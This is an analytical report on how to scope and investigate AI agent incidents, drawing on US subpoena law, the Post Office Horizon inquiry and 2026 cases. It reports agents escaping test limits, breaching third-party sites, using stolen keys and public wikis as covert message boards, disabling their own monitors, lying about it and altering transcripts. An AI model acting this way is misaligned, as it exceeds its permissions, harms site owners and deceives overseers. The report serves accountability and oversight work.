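In the United States, an agency with investigative powers generally decides for itself how far to look, and a court considers the matter only if the target resists. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had ordered Morton Salt and other companies to stop certain trade practices. It later demanded detailed reports to check that they had complied, and the company objected. The Court upheld the demand. Under its test, a court should enforce an agency's demand for a company's information if it meets three conditions:

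- the agency has authority to conduct the inquiry;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The agency does not have to show that anybody probably broke the law. According to Lexplug's *United States v. Morton Salt Co*, a summary for law students, the Court compared the agency with a grand jury, a panel of citizens that can gather evidence before anyone faces charges. According to the same summary, the ruling largely removed the objection that an agency is on a fishing expedition.

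The Court had laid the basis for this a few years earlier in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946; official summary on Justia). It found that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches limits authorised demands for relevant company records only when they are too vague or too broad.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943) bears even more directly on widening an investigation. The Secretary of Labor was investigating a manufacturer with government contracts and subpoenaed its records. Before enforcing the subpoena, a trial court wanted to decide whether the law applied to the company's separate plants. The Supreme Court held that this was the Secretary's decision. The reasoning seems to carry over to AI developers, though a court might not treat models like factories. If it did, a developer would struggle to block a demand for records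 about its other models by arguing that only the prototype mattered.

Breadth alone is also a weak objection. Later courts have cited the Eighth Circuit's *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961) in holding that they should not refuse to enforce a subpoena merely because it is broad, if the material is relevant. They can still reduce the burden on the business. In *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Hermann* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court approved an order that gave the agency the documents it sought but arranged to disturb the business as little as possible.

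If an attorney general wanted to know whether OpenAI misled the public about how well it contained its agents, records of the 26 May activity and the wiki posts would be relevant because they bear on what the company knew. A demand for "all documents about safety" would invite a challenge. The attorney general could much more easily defend a demand for transcripts since 1 May in which an agent used credentials that OpenAI had not given it, even though this might produce more material.

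These cases concern federal agencies, and state officials' powers depend on their own states' laws. Authority is probably the condition most likely to restrict state officials. Alabama's attorney general can investigate harm to people in Alabama, but would have to explain why posts on a German wiki matter to that inquiry. The *Morton Salt* test permits a wide investigation, but nobody can use it to make an agency look further than it wants to.

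### Terms of reference in British public inquiries

A British public inquiry has less freedom to set its own limits. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister can order an inquiry into events that have caused public concern. The minister writes its terms of reference after consulting the proposed chair, and the inquiry can use its powers only within those terms. The minister may amend the terms at any time if the public interest requires it, but must first consult the chair and then tell Parliament the new terms.

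The chair can therefore ask for a wider scope but cannot widen it alone. The minister can use the same power to narrow an inquiry that has become inconvenient. In 2014 a parliamentary committee proposed that ministers should need the chair's consent to set or change the terms, according to Local Government Lawyer. In January 2024 the Act still required ministers only to consult the chair.

### The Post Office Horizon inquiry

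Horizon is the sales and accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 2000. When its figures showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and told the courts that the figures were reliable. In a civil case that 555 claimants brought, a judge found serious failings in both the system and the Post Office. The case ended in a settlement in December 2019.

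The government set up an inquiry in September 2020. Its original terms, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), limited it to six listed matters and excluded the Post Office's prosecution function and questions of criminal law. The inquiry had no compulsory powers, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had promised to cooperate. The department responsible for the inquiry was one of the institutions whose decisions were in question, so, like OpenAI in July 2026, it had a say in the limits of its own scrutiny.

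The inquiry lost evidence because the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, which had driven the civil case, refused to take part under such narrow terms. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *September 2021 Progress Update from the Chair* (2021), Sir Wyn Williams wrote that he knew the refusal might deprive him of a very substantial source of material.

On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office's conduct had made fair trials impossible and that the prosecutions offended the court's sense of justice. Evidence also emerged in the appeals that the Post Office had told staff to shred documents that could undermine its position, according to the Consultation Institute's *Post office counters injustice inquiry prompts claim for consultation*. Williams then asked for statutory powers and changes to the inquiry's terms of reference. He explained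 in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Statement from the Chair, 19 May 2021* (2021) that the judgment had opened important lines of enquiry, some of them previously undisclosed.

The minister agreed, and the inquiry became statutory on 1 June 2021. The new terms, set out in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Terms of reference*, required it to establish how the Post Office had used Horizon data when taking action against people it blamed for shortfalls. They no longer excluded prosecutions, and they extended the review of management and whistleblowing from current arrangements to past ones. The damages settlement remained outside the scope, although the inquiry could examine the events leading up to it.

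Williams said he had always considered himself free to examine how the Post Office decided to prosecute, but understood why others had read the terms differently. If he was right, part of the change only clarified what the terms already allowed. The more useful lesson for anyone drafting terms may be that vague exclusions can keep witnesses away even when the chair does not intend to apply them.

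Widening the inquiry also pushed back its report, from summer 2021 to autumn 2022, and the inquiry missed the later date too because it had so many documents to consider. The argument over scope continued under the new terms. Kevan Jones, an MP who had campaigned for the victims, wanted them to go further, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal public inquiry finally begins*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Key Documents* page lists submissions about scope from five participants as late as September 2022.

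The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry managed the extra breadth partly by listing the issues it would explore separately from the terms of reference that set its limits (*Statement of Approach 004*). It drafted the list and invited the main participants to comment. An AI investigation could do the same. OpenAI's seven questions served as both the limits and the list, so the investigation could not follow up a promising lead on training.

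### When to widen

The Horizon inquiry suggests three grounds for widening an investigation of an AI system, each of which can justify a different kind of widening. The first is recurrence, as the courts found that the same thing had happened to dozens of people. The second is a shared cause, as the prosecutions relied on the same software. The third is a risk to records, as there was evidence that somebody had ordered documents destroyed.

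Investigators have evidence of recurrence when they find at least one other episode of similar behaviour that they can connect to the developer. The activity of 26 May would qualify. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported in September that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but most of the finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had linked most of the newly found sites to a company. Such unconfirmed sightings would justify asking OpenAI to check whether its agents had visited those sites, but not opening all of its records.

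Investigators can also look for recurrence by drawing transcripts at random from other weeks and other tests. If agents misbehave in 1 per cent of runs, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. If investigators find none, they can reasonably stop, provided that they would recognise the behaviour. For something that happens once in a thousand runs, they would need about 3,000 transcripts for the same chance. They should spread the sample across separate tests, because agents that recruit one another tend to misbehave together. Sampling would not rule out a rare catastrophe, but it would be an easy way to find out whether a pattern exists.

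Investigators should also examine whatever else the cause of the reported harm affected. If a training task rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, investigators should look at every model that learned from it. If agents abused a shared password, investigators should look at every workload that used it. The developer's own precautions can help investigators decide what to include. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype and models derived from it. A developer that shuts down a model because of an incident cannot easily argue that the model is irrelevant to the investigation.

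When records are at risk, investigators may need to secure a lot of material before they know whether they will read it. They may also need to look beyond their original date range to check whether evidence from within that range is reliable. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had gained control of the cluster that ran it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July. This limit made the evidence for the period they were permitted to investigate less certain.

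Whoever widens the scope, on whatever ground, should put the new limits and the reasons in writing, even though British ministers may announce amended terms to Parliament orally. The company then knows what it has to answer, and the public can see if the scope later shrinks. Investigators should set a new end date at the same time.

Investigators also have to decide whether to publish what they have found so far. Williams chose not to issue interim conclusions, because he might have had to change them and did not want people to think he had closed off any line of inquiry. His caution makes sense for findings of blame, but less so for the basic facts of an AI incident, since a developer may release several new models before a wide investigation ends. Investigators could publish the sequence of events when they widen the scope, and their conclusions about causes when they finish.

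## Searching a developer's own records for unreported harms

To find out whether an AI system's harmful behaviour was a one-off, investigators have to look for other episodes, and the developer's own records are usually the best place to start. A look-back review is a search of past records for harms that nobody noticed or reported at the time. OpenAI began one after the attack on Hugging Face, and by 26 September 2026 it had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

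The developer nearly always runs the search, so it chooses the data, as it did for METR and Redwood. Outsiders can still judge the result if they know how the developer searched and can estimate how much it missed.

### How a look-back review works

Reviewers first choose a period and a set of systems. Starting from the day agents first had the means to cause such harm, for example when they gained internet access, is safer than starting from the first known harm, because earlier harms may have gone unnoticed. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour, the earliest from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A review that started with the message boards of May 2026 would have missed that earliest case.

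The search should cover tests that other organisations run on the developer's models. On 29 July Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, told OpenAI that a mistake in its set-up had let models reach the public internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had been told that they had no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target's name happened to match a real website's, and a model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there. Reviewers who looked only at OpenAI's own tests would probably have missed this.

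Next, reviewers define what counts as a harm, which can matter more than the search itself. The Business Times notes that OpenAI officials knew about the posts on the German wiki and chose not to disclose them. The company later said that the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A better search would not have helped, because OpenAI had already found the posts and its definition excluded them. A useful definition describes actions, such as "the agent used a credential that nobody had given it", because reviewers can check actions against a log but can only guess whether an agent meant harm.

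The simplest method is to search for particular text. Hugging Face's access tokens, for example, normally begin with the same few characters, so a text search can find any that agents copied into their transcripts. Reviewers can also list every outside address that agents contacted and cross off the ones their tasks required. These searches take little effort, and an outsider can easily repeat them, but they find only what somebody thought to look for.

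An AI classifier, a model that reads each transcript and scores how well it fits the definition, can find more because it may recognise misbehaviour that nobody described in detail beforehand. It also makes mistakes, and when harm is rare, its false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. In an invented example, a developer has a million transcripts, 100 of which contain real harm. The classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. People then have to read 10,089 transcripts, of which fewer than one in 100 contains harm. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 42 working weeks. The developer can set the classifier to flag fewer transcripts, but it will then miss some of the 90.

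Reviewers should first try the classifier on episodes they already know about, such as the use of stolen tokens on 26 May. If it misses those, they have little reason to trust it to find others. Even if it finds them, it may still miss other episodes, because the known ones are likely to be more conspicuous.

People have to check the search results, because a classifier might excuse an agent's misbehaviour after adopting its point of view, as METR's analysis agents did. Reviewers also need to see the agent's instructions, since a login that is part of the job in one task can be unauthorised in another.

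Then they grade each case. A failed attempt may deserve a high grade because it might succeed next time, so it makes sense to record actual and potential harm separately. OpenAI's system for deciding what to publish, introduced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, sorts cases mainly by how much work they need. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further investigation within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

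Finally, the developer notifies the people affected. It must first decide how sure it needs to be. If it waits for certainty, victims lose time in which they could have changed passwords or checked their own logs. If it notifies everyone whose site an agent touched, many will spend time looking for harm that didn't occur.

### OpenAI's review

OpenAI's search covers about 50 petabytes of records, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). AI systems filter the records for possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. The company uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips for this, which cost more than $500,000 a day. One day of this computing costs more than all the model credits METR's investigators used in their inquiry.

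Even with that much hardware, OpenAI probably cannot have a capable model read everything. Fifty petabytes shared among 7,000 chips is about seven terabytes each, or something like seven million long novels per chip if all of it were plain text. Much of it may be images, duplicates or machine logs, but a search this large almost certainly needs quick, crude filters to discard most of the material first. An outsider most needs to know what those filters discard.

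OpenAI originally treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, because the agents had compromised a whole platform. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company attributes the attack to models that resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. A misaligned model, in this sense, pursues a task in ways its developer did not want. The change of view widened the search to include behaviour that no security team would normally record as a breach. The published categories, summarised in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, are:

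- getting past access controls;
- using login details or keys that somebody had left exposed;
- query or command injection, in which an agent enters text that a website mistakenly runs as an instruction;
- reaching the internal workings of a running program without permission;
- "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's sites, for instance by using a public wiki as a message board.

On 25 September OpenAI said that it had notified dozens of third parties. It started with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls or interrupted a service, or had otherwise harmed a site, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI also reported that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and it was removing user images from hosting sites. Those affected may therefore include people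 who had never heard of the agents' tasks.

TechSpot reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Agents did not necessarily hack all of them, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public. That seems the right policy, since a website's owner can usually settle the question faster than OpenAI can. OpenAI repeated that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but said it expected to notify more organisations.

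Some of the affected sites belong to governments and universities. MeriTalk cites reports in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal that they include sites of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of Commerce and Education. OpenAI says research tasks often send models to authoritative sources of public information. A model looking for population figures, for example, would naturally go to the website of the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department. If that explanation is right, reviewers can list the kinds of source each task called for and first check what agents did on those sources.

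OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies, though they are free to identify themselves. This protects victims whose weaknesses have not been fixed, but makes it hard for anyone outside the company to check the list against other evidence.

California's lawsuit added a second total in November, alleging at least 80 losses of control. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint puts the number of cases already public at 27, while Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28. Either figure is roughly a third of the alleged total.

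The 80 incidents and the 100 organisations are hard to compare, because one runaway group of agents can affect dozens of sites and another can affect none. An investigator would need more than the figure of 80 to work out how often agents escape. They would also need the number of test runs and the definition of losing control, which OpenAI has an obvious interest in making narrow.

### The Medicare portal

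The Australian case shows how long a victim can wait. An agent that was researching public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on Medicare's statistics portal. TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorised access went no further than this portal, and that the agent activity on several other Australian government sites involved public information. The dates are more troubling than the access itself:

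- 18 June 2026: the agent gets into the portal.
- August: OpenAI becomes aware of it.
- 10 September: OpenAI tells the Australian government.
- 6 October: a parliamentary hearing takes up the case.

The government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found out at some point in August, 44 to 74 days after the access, and the government learned 10 to 40 days after that. OpenAI could shorten the first delay with better monitoring or an earlier search, but it could shorten the second only by deciding faster to tell the victim.

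A first notice does not have to contain a finished analysis, although OpenAI could reasonably say that it needed some time to establish what the agent had reached and which agency to contact. The portal's owner could have started checking its own logs the day it heard, before routine deletion removed any of them.

OpenAI's September framework probably would not have sped things up. It puts cases that may require telling a third party on the slow track, which has no deadline. The six-day and 12-day targets therefore apply mostly to incidents that affected nobody outside the company, and the people who need information most urgently have no date to rely on.

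### The reviews at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic, like OpenAI, found such cases. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations that were set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

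A fourth case so soon after the first three could mean that the original review was unfinished, that it had missed something, or that the incident was new. Each explanation would justify a different response, so a company that adds to an earlier total should say when the incident happened, when it was found, and why the earlier search did not include it.

A much smaller review took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which agents attacked simulated networks. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters. On the morning of 28 July a security monitor detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

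They then reviewed all 122 runs, which involved seven models, by scanning the transcripts automatically and having experts examine them by hand. They catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

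| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer could fairly count these events as 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of connected episodes. AISI explains that most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and that later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Developers that want to look good can choose the largest unit to get the lowest count, and critics can do the opposite, so a review should publish counts in more than one unit.

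AISI's review is easier to trust than OpenAI's, mostly because it was small. Staff knew exactly which runs belonged in it and could look at all of them. They also published the number of runs, so readers can work out rates. But the review covered only one evaluation, and AISI said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed, so 19 is not a total for the institute.

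AISI's monitoring was also weaker than the one-hour response suggests. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had not used Tor, staff might have discovered the fake identities much later.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert, and told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, before publishing its report. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agent had contacted.

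### Estimating what a search missed

Investigators can test a developer's claim that it has found no further cases by comparing two independent searches of the same records. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Let N be the unknown number of harmful episodes, n1 the number that the first search finds, n2 the number that the second finds, and m the number that both find. If the searches are independent, the second should find about the same share of the first search's episodes as it finds of all episodes. So m / n1 ≈ n2 / N, which rearranges to:

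N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, a keyword search finds 40 episodes, a classifier finds 45, and 20 appear in both. The estimated total is 40 × 45 / 20, or 90. Together, the searches find 65 different episodes, so they probably miss about 25.

The estimate is only approximate, because chance could easily have produced an overlap of 16 or 24, which would change it to about 113 or 75. People must also remove false alarms before counting. Two searches rarely make the same mistakes, so false alarms raise n1 and n2 without raising m much, which makes the estimate too high.

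The searches are seldom independent, which is the more serious difficulty. Some episodes are easy for any search to find, because the agent wrote openly about what it was doing, and others are hard for every search. The invented example below has 100 conspicuous episodes and 100 quiet ones. Each search finds 60 per cent of the conspicuous ones but only 10 per cent of the quiet ones.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
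|---|---|---|---|
| Actual episodes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First search finds | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Second search finds | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Both find | 36 | 1 | 37 |

The formula gives 70 × 70 / 37, or about 132, but the true number is 200. The searches found 103 different episodes, so an investigator would think they had missed about 29 when they had missed 97. The estimate is too low because both searches concentrate on the same conspicuous cases. This makes the overlap m, which the formula divides by, larger than it would be if the searches were independent.

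In the worst case, a developer runs the same classifier twice, gets nearly identical results, and the formula gives an estimate that almost nothing remains to be found. Two different models with similar training and the same definition of harm might not do much better. If anything, the estimate is more useful as a minimum, provided that the searches cover the same records. If one covers only May and the other only July, they will find few of the same harms and the estimate will be far too high.

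Investigators can make the searches more independent by using different evidence. One team could search the agents' reasoning while another, without seeing the first team's results, searches only network logs. Searches by people outside the company are better still. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California's figure of 80 is higher than the number outside researchers have found independently. That comparison does not show how many of the outsiders' findings were already on OpenAI's list.

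An attorney general who obtained OpenAI's list of incidents could estimate how much its review catches by checking the list for incidents that outsiders also discovered. If nine out of ten were on it, the review would probably be catching about 90 per cent of the kind of activity that outsiders can see. Investigators would have to use the list as it stood before the outsiders published, because OpenAI could have added their discoveries afterwards. They would still learn little about break-ins that left no public trace.

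Investigators can also check the search by having people read a random sample of the records it passed over. If the readers find no harm in n records, then by the rule of three investigators can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harm among the passed-over records is below 3 / n. The rule holds because, when the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3.

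Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search did not flag two million transcripts, and people read a random 3,000 of them without finding any harm. The rate of harm could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean up to 2,000 missed harmful transcripts. To lower that upper limit to 20, they would have to read 300,000 transcripts. These figures assume that the readers recognise every harmful transcript. If they notice only four in five, the upper limit for the smaller sample rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

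In AISI's tests, the five other models did nothing unsanctioned in 44 runs. By the same rule, their true rate could be as high as 3 / 44, or about 7 per cent, which is above GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of one run in 35, or about 3 per cent. The data therefore cannot show that the five behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither method can detect an episode that left no record. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, KPBS reports. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that in October one agent switched off alerts meant for the security team, and another removed its own monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off, and that it had no satisfying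 explanation yet. Agents have also altered transcripts, so even a complete set of records may be wrong.

Investigators can look for gaps in a developer's records by comparing those that different systems produce. Computing bills and scheduling logs, for instance, should show when each agent ran and for how long. If they list 10,000 runs in a week and the archive holds transcripts for only 9,400, investigators should start with the 600 runs without transcripts.

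## Harms found by outsiders and through reporting duties

People outside a developer cannot compare its transcripts with its computing bills, but they can search other people's websites for traces of its agents. In late August 2026 a small group of researchers found thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki this way. Some people at OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks.

### The Nightingale Collective and the German wiki

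The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and her colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They started looking because OpenAI had admitted, after the attack on Hugging Face, that agents in a test had reached the open internet. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they used their own language model to simulate how such agents would behave, which led them to DSEwiki. The wiki was a promising place to look because anyone could edit it but few people did.

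They published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The agents' task was to look up facts on the web under time pressure, usually five questions in a row. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. The agents got round this with GET requests, which browsers send to fetch pages. Most modern sites change nothing in response, but some older wikis accept edits this way. Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) explains that many agents had the same questions, so an agent that found an answer on the wiki could give it immediately.

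By the time the researchers arrived, the wiki's moderator had spent weeks deleting the posts. This hid the pages, but the wiki keeps a history of every edit longer than 64 characters. The researchers used that history to rebuild all but a few pages, which are permanently lost, and put a copy online for anyone to download. They removed personal information and left out human activity, except the moderator's deletions.

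Press reports give different totals for the agents' posts. The collusion.wiki report counts about 18,000 across several sites. SiliconANGLE reports that roughly 17,000 of these were on DSEwiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. Early news stories said "more than 15,000", which is consistent with both, but Mynavi News wrongly placed all 18,000 on DSEwiki. Totals much above 18,000 exceed the researchers' count, although the researchers may have missed some short edits on deleted pages.

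### How the researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI

The agents used more than 3,700 names, about half of which referred to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". This was a useful lead but weak evidence, because anyone can type a name into a wiki. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies.

The visits to the wiki were better evidence. On 21 June, 13 internet addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the site. According to Mynavi News, The Hacker News confirmed that they belonged to the company, and SiliconANGLE reports that the visitors browsed as a person would. Another 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited on 26 June. The agents' edits stopped on 22 June, the day after the first visits, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

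The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and probably shut the activity down. The timing makes this likely, but the visits alone could not prove that anyone at OpenAI had intervened. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a post on X. Without that admission, the evidence against OpenAI would have been strong but circumstantial.

The researchers could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds. They also do not know whether the task was part of training or testing.

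They believe that these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, while the Hugging Face agents began in a test without internet access, and the wiki contains no trace of the message board on OpenAI's package server. OpenAI also says the two cases are unrelated, but they may be connected through the people who handled them. If staff saw on 21 June that agents were evading a ban on writing to the internet, an investigator would want to know whether the staff who let a different test continue on 27 June had heard about it. The METR and Redwood investigation could not pursue this, because the period it covered began four days after the main run of edits ended.

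Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argued that the episode provided important missing information, partly because it showed that a harmless task could lead to this behaviour. This is persuasive, since an explanation of the Hugging Face attack based only on the hacking test cannot account for agents that were looking up statistics. Mowshowitz also wants disclosure to be mandatory.

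People also disagree about how serious the posts were. OpenAI said that they did not amount to a security incident, but Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Most of the posts were closer to spam, but the collusion.wiki report also describes agents impersonating the site's moderators and trying to exploit weaknesses that would let them run code in visitors' browsers.

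### Traces on other sites

Because the Nightingale researchers published their data, others could search for the same phrases elsewhere. Axios reported that within hours a German AI researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had found more sites by giving the data to his own agent. By 9 September Reuters had reviewed the work of six sets of investigators for a story that CNA ran as *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Most of them matched text or usernames from DSEwiki with text on other sites, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Some also traced posts to Azure addresses.

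The investigators reported different numbers of new sites. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer, had found at least 10, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI had counted 18, and Von Arx's group had 23 credible finds. Reuters could not verify every claim. Several of the affected wikis share one host, so part of the difference may come from whether people count hosts or individual wikis.

DeGraff's work shows that this kind of matching can use more than a shared phrase. Agents wrote one address at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission ten times, in different forms, on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had built for a high-school class. Inc. Russia reports that he found the same address on a University of Toronto link-shortening service that publishes visit statistics for each short link. Agents had stored messages in those statistics, which a casual reader would see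 only as an odd traffic log.

On a similar service at Vanderbilt University, DeGraff found more than 200 requests to an FBI crime-statistics database. Some included a working access key, which agents had found exposed online and then copied into a page that anyone could read. DeGraff reported the key to the FBI and the university without trying it. The database publishes crime statistics, so the agents had not reached secret records, the researchers told Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. DeGraff was right not to try the key, because an outsider who tests a stolen key to prove a point may be breaking into the same system as the agents.

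All these searches started from the DSEwiki posts, so they tended to find more activity by the same group of agents. They would have missed an agent working on a different task and writing in a different style. The agreement that there were more than ten sites is therefore weak evidence of how many other groups of agents were active.

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), from Transluce and several other organisations, extended the search to the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses on a user's behalf and publishes what it finds. Agents used the service to get round their own restrictions, because it would fetch pages that they could not. The researchers found evidence of this dating from 6 March to 16 September 2026. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics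 requested them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address.

They also found three attempted break-ins:

- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May;
- Data USA, a site that publishes American public statistics, on 28 May;
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, on 20 and 21 June.

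In each case the agents tried common hacking techniques after ordinary requests had failed. Cable and colleagues linked the second and third cases to the DSEwiki agents because the targets, techniques and dates matched. They saw no sign that any attempt succeeded, but could not rule out success because some scans on the service are private. They found weaker evidence of similar activity as early as November 2025. Their work matters most because it showed that agents were getting round their limits at least two months before the wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face.

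### Victims, employees and journalists

Victims are often the first to notice harm, as Hugging Face's staff were in July, but a victim may have no reason to suspect an AI developer. DSEwiki's moderator noticed early, on 2 June, but took the posts for spam. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch.

Large organisations can investigate for themselves once they know what to look for. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, reported edits, mostly in test areas, that it attributed to OpenAI's agents (*OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects*, 2026). The agents also changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to fetch data from other sites through it, and tried and failed to break into a note-taking service. They sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial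 outage of Wikidata's query service in May. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It also complained about the effort that attribution required, which a volunteer running a hobby wiki could not have managed.

Employees may know things that victims may be unable to find out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI staff told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on staff. Both statements could be true, since the staff accused executives and the denial covered lawyers, and nobody has settled the dispute in public.

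Journalists can get answers that a company has refused to give others. After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says that OpenAI refused to answer. The company confirmed the wiki incident the day after Reuters published its story. The Business Times found that OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, only after outsiders had reported it. But journalists usually need a source or a finding to publish, and here they had both.

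METR collected 44 incidents by another route, relying on companies that agreed to take part. This lets METR learn about behaviour that left no trace outside the developer and compare cases across companies, which a victim or a single company's employee cannot easily do. But it depends on what those companies noticed and handed over. The total does not show how often incidents occur, and a company with poor monitoring could contribute fewer incidents than one that monitors carefully.

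Public registers collect what these routes turn up, so their quality depends on their sources. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs an automated monitor of news about AI incidents, which created two entries for the German wiki case on 4 September. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the case to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023. Both dates are wrong, and anyone tallying entries would count the case twice. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is more useful because it attributes each claim and links to the original investigation. Registers are good for finding cases, but investigators should not use them to measure how often harm occurs.

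### What OpenAI disclosed afterwards

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident, it said it had historically treated misalignment as a research matter, to be described in papers and in the documents that accompany new models. It also said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misbehaviour that was not a security incident. This is plausible, since companies do have established routines for telling people about hacks. But OpenAI could have written to the owner of the wiki that its agents had flooded without such a standard.

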